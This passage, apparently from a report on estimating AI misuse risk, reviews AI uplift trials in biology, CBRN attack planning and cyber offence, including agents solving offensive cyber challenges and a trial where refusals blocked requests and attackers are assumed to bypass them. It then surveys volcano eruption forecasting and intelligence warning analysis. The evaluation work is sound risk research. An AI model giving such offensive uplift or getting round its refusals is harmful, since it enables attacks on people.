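The forecasters' median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Whether that was the right amount depends on how much of the risk comes from novices. When the forecasters supposed that a future trial had found a fivefold uplift, their median rose to 0.7 per cent, about 2.3 times the original 0.3. If nothing else changed, five times as many capable novices would pose five times the risk. The total would then be about 2.3 times as high if novices account for about a third of the risk now (2/3 + 5 × 1/3 is about 2.3), with the rest coming from accidents and people who already have the skills.

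The same assumption roughly explains the fall. The forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed and then learned that about 5 per cent had. If a third of the 0.3 per cent risk shrinks to a fifth of its size, the total falls to 0.22 per cent. The panel's median answers are thus consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that a third is correct. The answers also moved closer together once people had seen the result and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't show they are right either.

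### Other trials

The AI models in the Active Site trial had excellent test scores. METR (2026) notes that one of them, o3, had beaten 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting. A panel that relied on this score alone would have had good reason to expect substantial uplift.

On computer-based tasks, AI models of the same generation did bring a large uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the virology troubleshooting test, it rose from 5 to 28 per cent, above the experts' 22 per cent. The only benchmark without a gain was a virology design exercise. All the novices had received the key scientific paper for it, so the control group already had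 much of the information an AI model could have provided.

These novices were answering the same kinds of questions that developers use to test their AI models, and in many cases they could copy the AI's answer. Even so, they often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studies attack planning, which falls between answering test questions and doing laboratory work. A team mostly from Amazon had people with a little scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, using either an AI model or a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with AI sometimes earned ratings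 equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. A study of this type can't fully check experts' judgement, because the outcome it measures is itself the graders' opinion of whether a plan would work.

In cybersecurity, the results changed within months. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of its 157 participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in three simulated attacks. Most of the uplift was not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5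 points for people with technical backgrounds.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Murray and colleagues assume in their risk models that attackers have bypassed such safeguards, so the trial probably understates the uplift relevant to those models.

RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI models working as agents, which run commands themselves instead of advising a person. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, and that the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. They tested AI models rather than people and had no control group, but a novice who can install the program and type such prompts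 presumably gets nearly the full benefit.

Similarly, Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in a hacking contest, 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may reflect which teams chose to use it.

Overestimates of AI's help also occur outside misuse. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted that AI would shorten the work by nearly 40 per cent, and the developers themselves had predicted 24 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20 per cent, so experts who judge uplift by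 how helpful an AI model feels may also overestimate it. METR's later data, with newer tools, suggested a time saving, but the estimate was unreliable because some developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

### Why high scores brought so little help

The usual explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. However, 55 per cent of novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people confuse manual techniques, which a beginner can learn alone in weeks,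 with the ability to diagnose new kinds of failure, which takes years. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the cloning task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original records showed 56 of them requesting the right materials and only 12 succeeding. Those figures overstate how many failed at the laboratory work, because many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested any materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who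 could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did.

If better advice had given all 60 a workable design and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate for cloning would have been about 32 per cent instead of 16, compared with 18 per cent for the internet group. This estimate is generous, because people who picked the right DNA may also have been better at laboratory work, but it shows that wrong advice could have hidden a substantial uplift. Practical skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed.

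Users may also fail to get an AI model to do all it can. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the AI models alone. However, people in the Active Site trial who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit, and people who use AI heavily do not necessarily use it well. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 AI models handle poor prompts much better than those of 2025 did, so a user's lack of skill matters less as AI models improve, even if the user learns nothing.

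The benchmarks may also leave out the steps where attackers get stuck. Experts wrote the virology questions, in technical language, about problems that somebody had already identified. A novice may not recognise that anything has gone wrong, or know what to ask. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that hacking tests measure technical ability but not the operational factors or impact of a real attack. In both the biology and the cyber trials, AI helped more with early progress than with finishing. An expert who sees a high score should therefore ask which step stops most attackers, and whether the test includes it.

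The age of the AI models is the best explanation in cybersecurity. Newer AI models in an agent program solved the same RAND challenges that people with chatbots could not. The retest changed both the AI models and how they were used, so it can't separate the two effects. The evidence in biology is less direct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 AI models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Machines can also take over some of the manual lab work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA.

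After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They may have overcorrected. In the cyber retest, a small uplift quickly became a large one, and experts who had lowered their estimates after RAND's first trial would soon have needed to raise them again.

If practical skill is the obstacle, the probability of harm should stay fairly flat however high the test score goes, until robots or better forms of instruction remove the obstacle. If wrong advice is the obstacle, the probability should rise as AI models improve. The two expert groups in SaferAI's pilot disagreed partly over this kind of question, and the trials so far give each side some support.

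### Stating a number or admitting ignorance

The main reason for experts to give numbers despite errors this large is that a decision depends on an estimate whether or not anybody writes it down. A developer that releases an AI model after a high score has acted as if the extra risk were acceptable. A written estimate can also be tested, and Active Site's result was informative largely because the forecasters had recorded their predictions beforehand.

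A rough mapping should, however, at least beat a simple rule that ignores the score. In the Active Site trial, a forecaster who assumed that AI made no difference would have predicted a ratio of 1, which is closer to the observed 0.8 than the ratio from any group's median forecasts. The same assumption would have failed badly on the computer-based biology tasks. Experts are useful only if they can tell such cases apart, so a panel that always expects large uplift, or never does, adds nothing to a simple rule.

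*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability hides how little experts know. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this share, about 17 per cent, the Belief in a star. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 67 per cent. Someone who had to state a single probability might say 33 per cent, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

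An expert can report the same information as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the harm will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N)

Two experts can give the same probability even if one knows much less than the other. Suppose they consider whether an AI model with a certain score would double novices' success in a laboratory. One assigns 0.5 to yes, 0.5 to no and 0 to ignorance, while the other assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If ignorance is split equally between yes and no, both give a probability of 50 per cent, but the second expert has very little evidence and should change their mind much more readily after a trial. Organisers who see only the two probabilities can't tell that a trial would be worth paying for.

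The method can also show what two groups disagree about. In an earlier study of extinction risk from AI, a concerned group gave a probability of 25 per cent and a sceptical group gave 0.1 per cent. Lohn shows that both could hold the same Belief of 0.05 per cent, with the sceptics answering (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). The groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

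Combining several experts' judgments is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining probability to "don't know", their combined Belief is 32 per cent and their Plausibility 100 per cent. If they instead assign it to "no catastrophe", one standard rule gives 4.2 per cent for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn concedes that no rule is always best, that some lead to paradoxes, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have had less practice with them.

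A developer using this approach must also choose whether to set a limit on Plausibility or on Belief. When little is known about an AI model, a limit on Plausibility would almost always block it, while a limit on Belief would let it through. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the harm and against it. That seems sensible for biological catastrophes. For the success of an ordinary cyberattack, a probability with a range is easier to defend because, as Lohn says, intrusions are common enough to provide statistics.

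### Scoring experts on uplift trials

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey could draw on anything they knew about AI and laboratories, so the survey did not isolate whether experts can judge uplift from test scores. In a direct test, a panel would receive an unnamed AI model's benchmark scores, a description of the participants and tasks, and the control group's success rate, then predict the success rate of the group with AI. Providing the control group's rate matters because the virologists' largest mistake was about novices in general.

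A second panel would get the same material without the scores. If the panel with scores did no better, the scores would have added nothing useful to the experts' judgement. Organisers would have to use trials with unpublished results, since experts could otherwise recall the answer.

The scoring should also penalise ranges that are too narrow. One common rule treats the top of the range as a value that the result should exceed one time in ten. If the result is lower, the penalty is 0.1 times the distance between them, and if it is higher, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance. An expert who puts this upper value at 20 per cent is penalised 1.5 if the result is 5 per cent and 9 if it is 30 per cent. Setting the upper value very high avoids the heavier penalty but increases the lighter one, so experts do best by reporting what they believe.

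The trials would also need several AI models with different scores. Comparing one AI model with none can show whether experts expect too much help, but not whether they rank AI models correctly or respond properly to a rising score. METR estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another AI model is fairly straightforward once the participants are there. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between.

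Group size is a bigger problem. A trial needs about 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 7 to 14 per cent. Organisers can get more information from the same number of people by choosing tasks that about half of participants complete, and by asking experts to predict progress at each step. But results from different steps are not independent when they come from the same participants, so 20 steps in one trial are a weaker test than 20 separate trials.

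If some experts consistently predicted better than others, organisers could give their answers more weight, as volcanologists do. That would be justified for nodes that concern ability, but it may not be for nodes that concern intent, because someone who predicts well what novices can do in a laboratory may have no special insight into how many of them would want to attack anyone.

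## How volcanologists turn monitoring data into eruption probabilities

Volcanologists can't see the magma beneath a volcano, so they infer what it is doing from instruments at the surface and then estimate the chance of an eruption. A panel on AI risk similarly has to infer real-world ability from test scores. Volcanologists sometimes have only hours to make their estimate, but they later find out whether the volcano erupted.

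Volcanologists mainly monitor earthquakes, ground movement and gas. Small earthquakes show where rock is breaking, and a continuous tremor can come from escaping gas or moving fluid. Magma collecting at depth raises the pressure and can push up the ground. Sulphur dioxide usually means magma is near the surface.

All of these signals can mislead. Hot water underground can also break rock, and rain or groundwater can remove sulphur dioxide before anyone measures it. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, a fall in sulphur dioxide could mean that the volcano was calming down, or that gas was trapped and an explosion was near. *Quantifying probabilities of eruption at a well-monitored active volcano*, a study of Etna by Brancato, Gresta and colleagues, notes that different eruptions follow different warning patterns and that some warning signals lead to no eruption.

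### Event trees

Volcanologists often organise these judgements in an event tree, a method that *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) helped to establish. The branches go from a general event to more specific ones, typically from unrest to moving magma, an eruption, its size and the places it reaches. Each probability is conditional on the branch before it, like the steps of an attack in the ransomware case.

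During a volcanic crisis on Guadeloupe in August 1976, a volcanologist estimated the chance of a large eruption in two steps. He or she put the chance that magma was present at 25 per cent, and the chance of a large eruption if magma was present at 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 12.5 per cent chance of a large eruption. If a third of large eruptions would reach a particular town, the chance of one reaching that town would be about 4 per cent.

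The probabilities can come from past eruptions, current trends, theory or expert judgement. The American government's volcano disaster team combines these sources to reach a consensus, according to *Use of Bayesian event trees in semi-quantitative volcano eruption forecasting*. The team weights each source based on the quality of the monitoring and how well the team knows the volcano's history.

### Regular forecasts on Montserrat

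The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995, when about 12,000 people lived on the island. The eruption destroyed the main town, and in June 1997 a flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how a panel appointed by the British government made the first full risk assessment in December 1997. The panel's successor, the Scientific Advisory Committee, usually met every six months.

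At each meeting, the scientists reviewed the latest readings, computer simulations and the behaviour of similar volcanoes. They then estimated the probabilities of about 10 to 30 events, typically over the next year. In one example from *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013), the committee estimated the chance, "GIVEN current conditions", that the first significant development within a year would be renewed lava flow. The median was 34 per cent, with a range from 6 to 66 per cent.

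The committee could examine the conditions it was asked about, whereas the ransomware experts had to imagine an AI model. The committee's forecasts applied only until a significant event changed those conditions, and then the scientists had to make new estimates. The fixed mapping from scores to harm that Murray and colleagues want would not be replaced in this way.

Repeating an elicitation need not take long. In 1995 and 1996, scientists on Montserrat often completed a targeted elicitation, including tests of the experts, in about an hour and processed the answers in another hour. This was fast because they asked only a few questions and already knew the volcano.

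### Cooke's classical model

The committee combined its members' answers using the classical model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke that gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well. As Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that the true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it should have a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

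Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should therefore fall into the four intervals in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. The calibration score compares these with the actual proportions:

calibration = 1 − F(2 × m × I), where I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here m is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the actual share of answers in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for comparing observed and expected counts. The score is roughly the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance.

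An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards concentrating probability on fewer values. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

The table shows a fictional example with five seed questions from the TU Delft course *3.7.3 The calibration score of the DM (2)*. The second column shows how many true answers fall below the low value, between the low value and the median, between the median and the high value, and above the high value.

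| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 0.00004 | 1.42 | Under 0.01% |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 43% |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 57% |

For expert B, the shares are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The empty interval adds nothing, so I = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.183. Multiplying by 2 × 5 gives 1.83, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.61. Expert A gave narrow ranges and missed every time, so A has almost no influence. C was less well calibrated than B but gets more weight because most of C's ranges were narrower.

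The true answer to the first question was 24. Weighting the experts equally gives a combined range of 3 to 32, while weighting them by performance gives 20 to 33. This isn't a fair test of the method, because the question was one of those used to set the performance weights.

Five questions are also too few. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, and they warn against reading much into moderate differences in calibration. With ten questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83. In one of their examples, an expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39 because four of the expert's medians are exactly right and the method counts those answers in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 per cent scored below that.

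That finding matters for the ransomware study, which used the experts' stated ranges without adjusting them. According to Hanea and Nane, equal weights often work well for central estimates, but performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. The choice of weights may therefore matter little for a safety threshold that uses the median estimate of harm, but much more for one that uses the 95th percentile.

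Suitable seed questions for AI panels are hard to find. Hanea and Nane advise using the same field and question format as the real questions, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Questions about unpublished ransom payment figures could show which experts understand ransomware today, but not which ones can judge how much an AI model would change it.

### How accurate the Montserrat forecasts were

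Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the committee's forecasts using the Brier Skill Score. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The skill score compares this with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the reference)

Suppose the reference is 50 per cent and the committee says 34 per cent. If the event does not happen, the reference's score is 0.25, the committee's is 0.116, and the skill is 0.54. If it does happen, the committee's score is 0.436 and the skill is −0.74.

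Of the committee's 110 forecasts, 84 (76 per cent) had positive skill. Of the 75 forecasts about life-threatening events, 61 had positive skill, which is 81 per cent, although both sources give 83. Aspinall notes that the failures included some important life-threatening scenarios.

Counting positive scores is a lenient test. Aspinall and Wadge describe the reference forecast only as "uninformed". If it gave every event an even chance, a committee that always said 10 per cent for events that happen 20 per cent of the time would score positively on 80 per cent of its forecasts, despite understating the probability by half. The average skill score, or a comparison of stated probabilities with how often the events happened, would be more informative.

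Other evidence also favours the committee. Aspinall and Wadge report that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had considered. The volcano had killed nobody since June 1997, although Aspinall and Wadge concede that few official decisions can be traced directly to the committee's advice.

### Setting thresholds at Campi Flegrei

The Montserrat scientists made new estimates as conditions changed. Scientists can instead agree in advance how readings will translate into probabilities. *BET_EF* (Marzocchi, Sandri and Selva, 2008) provides a tool for this, the Bayesian event tree for eruption forecasting. *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* (Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2012) applies it to Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic depression beside Naples where several hundred thousand people live. Campi Flegrei last erupted in 1538, so no instruments have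 recorded the lead-up to an eruption there.

The tool calculates the probability of an eruption within a month:

P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma | unrest) × P(eruption | magma, unrest)

Here "magma" means that moving magma is causing the unrest. Many readings have a lower and an upper threshold. A reading is normal below the lower threshold, fully anomalous above the upper one, and partly anomalous in between. The thresholds for earthquakes above magnitude 0.8 are 5 and 15 a day, so 10 a day is halfway. Other readings, such as the appearance of new fractures, are yes or no.

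The tool sets the probability of unrest equal to the largest anomaly among the relevant readings. If ten earthquakes a day were the only anomaly, that probability would be 50 per cent. For the next two steps, the tool weights each anomaly by how informative it is, then uses a function to convert the weighted anomalies into a probability.

About 30 experts chose the readings, thresholds and weights in five rounds over roughly five years. Selva and colleagues asked for thresholds because many volcanologists are not used to stating probabilities. In each round, the experts heard presentations and discussed the earlier results before answering privately. The table shows how they changed their thresholds for the rate of ground uplift that indicates unrest.

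| Round | Lower threshold (cm per month) | Upper threshold (cm per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

An uplift of 3 centimetres a month would barely have counted as anomalous under the first thresholds, but counts as fully anomalous under the last. Part of the early disagreement probably came from unclear definitions, because the experts defined the readings themselves until a committee standardised the definitions before the third round. The experts also agreed on how long an anomaly should count after it appears. Despite their growing agreement, the final thresholds could still be wrong, since there has been no eruption to test them against.

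The experts also weighted one another, without seed questions. Each could anonymously give one or two points to up to five colleagues for their understanding of the volcano. These weights produced similar medians to equal weights, but narrower ranges. Selva and colleagues consider the narrower ranges more informative, but peer votes may reflect reputation, and a narrower range is better only if it still contains the true value.

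When no reading is anomalous, the tool uses past data. From 1981 to 2009, 306 months began without unrest, and new unrest started in the equivalent of 7.4 of them, counting partial episodes as fractions. The tool begins by treating every probability of unrest as equally plausible, which adds one to the first count below and two to the second:

(7.4 + 1) / (306 + 2) = 2.7%

Since scientists still dispute what caused those episodes, the tool assigns a 50 per cent chance that magma is involved. To estimate the chance that moving magma leads to an eruption, Selva and colleagues started with a worldwide database in which about one in six periods of unrest at similar volcanoes ended in an eruption. If only half of those periods involved moving magma, the chance of an eruption given moving magma is one in three. Campi Flegrei had not erupted in any of its recent episodes, which lowers the figure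 to about 12 per cent. Multiplying 2.7, 50 and 12 per cent gives a monthly eruption probability of about 0.16 per cent. The 80 per cent range is 0.004 to 0.4 per cent.

Selva and colleagues then ran the tool on readings from 1981 to 2010. For the crisis that began in 1982, it put the monthly chance of an eruption at about 20 per cent, rising to nearly 40 per cent between June and September 1983. The authorities evacuated part of the area that October, and no eruption followed.

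A single crisis can't show whether those probabilities were right, but they look high. If the chance of an eruption was 40 per cent in each of the four summer months, the chance of no eruption in all four was 13 per cent. Including the previous 11 months, at 20 per cent each, lowers that to about 1 per cent. The test was also not fully independent, because the experts already knew about the crisis when they set the thresholds.

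Agreeing on the rules during a quiet period protects experts from pressure in an emergency. The Campi Flegrei experts could still revise their rules when new research appeared. Selva and colleagues intended the tool to assist expert panels during a crisis, not replace them.

### Guadeloupe, 1975–77

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally has about 15 small earthquakes a month, but in August 1976 it had almost 6,000. Steam explosions had begun in July, and on 12 August scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested that new magma was near the surface. Three days later the authorities ordered about 73,600 people to leave. The island's chief government official put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

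No magmatic eruption followed. The glass turned out to be from an eruption in 1530. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* that a few outspoken scientists had argued publicly over opposing "truths" instead of explaining the uncertainty, and that the crisis left many islanders distrustful of science.

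In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) later calculated what the evidence had justified. They used a Bayesian network, in which hidden conditions such as rising magma lead to observable signals such as shallow earthquakes. An event tree usually puts unrest before magma, but the University of South Florida's *Bayesian Belief Networks* points out that rising magma causes the unrest.

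Seven volcanologists estimated the network's probabilities over two days in 2007. They considered how likely each signal was if magma was rising and if it was not, which allowed for false alarms. Hincks and colleagues gave the experts equal weights because the group was small and its members had different specialities.

For 31 August 1976, the network gives a 50 per cent chance of no eruption within three months and about a 40 per cent chance of a magmatic one. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible, but that the evidence did not support the more confident scientists on either side. The mistaken report of fresh glass raised the estimate, but the median chance of a magmatic eruption had already reached 30 per cent in July, before that report.

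Hincks and colleagues also measured how much each signal would reduce uncertainty about an eruption. Shallow earthquakes were the most useful, while the sulphur dioxide and ground-tilt measurements available at the time added little. Every signal was weak evidence on its own, and although several together can be stronger, they are less so if something other than magma caused them all.

The experts could not fully forget what they had learned since 1976, and Hincks and colleagues acknowledge that discussion of later earthquake research may have influenced them. With no abnormal signals, the network puts the median chance of a magmatic eruption within three months at about 1 in 100 billion. This is very implausible, because it implies one such eruption every 25 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. The figure comes from combining many separate estimates, and none of the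 experts was asked for it. Hincks and colleagues caution that such numbers are not definitive. A detailed risk model of AI misuse could produce equally extreme results from individually reasonable answers.

In a similar network for AI risk, the hidden condition would be the AI model's real ability. Experts would have to estimate how often a model without that ability would still get a high score.

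### How the task compares with judging AI risk

Eruptions are easier to predict than harm from AI, partly because volcanologists can measure the physical effects of rising magma, which tends to break rock, lift the ground and release gas. An AI model's score on a hacking evaluation is much less closely tied to crime. Companies may also change their behavior in response to a forecast, which volcanoes do not do.

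Volcanologists can also learn from the records of other volcanoes, as they did when estimating that one in six periods of unrest leads to an eruption. No similar record exists of what happened after AI models reached a particular score. The scientists on Montserrat also had repeated chances to learn from their mistakes, because the volcano went through five phases of lava flow between November 1995 and February 2010 (Wadge, Voight and colleagues, *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*).

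Campi Flegrei is closer to the situation with AI because its experts had no recorded eruption there to learn from and still disagreed about what had caused earlier unrest. The false alarm over the glass on Guadeloupe resembles a high benchmark score that reflects familiarity with the test more than a general ability to attack. In both fields, catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the forecasts quickly.

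Panels on AI risk could still get more feedback by adding questions that will soon have answers, as the Montserrat committee did. They could ask whether any AI model will complete a particular cyber range within a year, or what the next uplift trial will find. If a panel asked ten such questions every six months, it would have about 100 forecasts to score after five years, almost as many as Aspinall and Wadge checked on Montserrat.

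## How intelligence analysts judge the chance of attack from warning indicators

Intelligence analysts face a problem that volcanologists do not, because a government planning a surprise attack hides its preparations. Since about 1948, American agencies have used indicator lists, which set out in advance the steps a country would probably take before going to war. Grabo explains in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that an indicator is a step on the list, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence that a country is taking it.

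Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she wrote in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, describes how analysts compile indicator lists. They start with what any country must do before attacking, such as supplying its troops, then add what they know of the particular army's doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. A good list is specific, and may break "mobilisation" into a dozen steps that an observer could notice.

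Analysts can't judge the chance of attack just by counting the indicators they have observed. Even a huge mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and the agencies will detect fewer still. The order of events is also a poor guide. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, whereas preparations to crush the 1956 Hungarian revolt took only a few days. Grabo prefers a chronology that records every relevant event or rumour by the date it happened, not the date somebody reported it. Analysts may then notice that several preparations began at the same time.

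### How the lists fail

Most steps towards war have explanations other than a planned attack. Armies move troops for exercises, and governments mobilise to defend themselves or put pressure on a neighbour. Indicator lists can also be out of date because they are based on past wars. Grabo considers China's intervention in Korea in 1950 invaluable to study, but warns that China's forces and procedures have changed since. Every crisis also includes steps that nobody had listed.

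A list of warning indicators that shows no unusual activity is weak evidence of safety. In 1962 the Soviet Union prepared and sent thousands of troops and whole missile regiments to Cuba without Western agencies noticing anything unusual inside the Soviet Union. Grabo points out that daily reports of a "normal" situation are usually right because things are normal about 95 per cent of the time. The reports would be nearly as accurate if the agencies had no information.

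The best-known failure came on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egypt had massed forces along the Suez Canal and called up reservists, but presented this as an exercise. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israel had also mobilised in the spring for an attack that never came. The exercise therefore seemed a good explanation for each new troop movement. American analysts made the same mistake, and an official post-mortem called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong", according to *Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique* (2022). Grabo lists 1973 among the cases in which the agencies had plenty of indications but too many people would not believe them.

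Shortly before the attack, the Soviet Union flew home the families of its advisers in Egypt and Syria. This was much harder to explain away than the earlier indications, because the Soviets had no reason to do it for an exercise. Grabo argues that real preparations differ from exercises because they include steps that countries rarely or never take in peacetime. A single such step can be stronger evidence than a long list of troop movements.

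### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an indicator points to an attack:

likelihood ratio = P(indicator | attack) / P(indicator | no attack)

Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst in 1973 started with a 10 per cent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst thinks troops would mass at the canal with a probability of 90 per cent before an attack and 80 per cent otherwise, because the exercise would also bring them there. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.125, and multiplying the odds by it raises the chance of attack to 11 per cent. The analyst then gives the Soviet families a 30 per cent probability of leaving before an attack and 3 per cent otherwise. This multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the chance to 56 per cent. These invented figures show why the size of the build-up mattered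 less than whether an exercise could explain it.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent of each other once we know whether an attack is coming. Suppose an analyst again starts with odds of 1 to 9 and sees two indicators with ratios of 4 and 3. If they are independent, the odds become 12 to 9, or a 57 per cent chance of attack. If the second is another report of the same event, it adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. Treating the repeated report as new evidence would nearly double the estimate.

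In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an account of work at the CIA in 1967, Zlotnick therefore tells analysts to combine closely related items, so that several broadcasts on the same propaganda theme, for example, count as one piece of evidence. Very different events can also overlap as evidence if they have a common explanation. In a 1970 paper, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick considers a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Both actions are signs of an invasion, but also of an attempt to frighten the neighbour into giving way. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

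| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of threats | Chance of troop movements | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 10% | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Pressure without invasion | 20% | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Neither | 70% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Taken separately, the threats have a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and the troop movements have one of 4.2. Multiplying them gives a 60 per cent chance of invasion, but the correct figure is 35 per cent. The threats already make "neither invasion nor pressure" unlikely, so the troop movements matter mostly as evidence of invasion rather than pressure, and they are weak evidence of that. Their ratio is only 1.5 once the analyst knows about the threats.

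An enemy can exploit the same mistake. Suppose an attacker plants ten reassuring signs, and an analyst judges each to be 0.8 times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the analyst multiplies the ten ratios, the odds of attack fall to about a ninth of their previous value, even though all the signs come from one deception plan. Grabo doubts that the Bayesian method protects against deception and thinks it may increase the danger.

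### The CIA's trials

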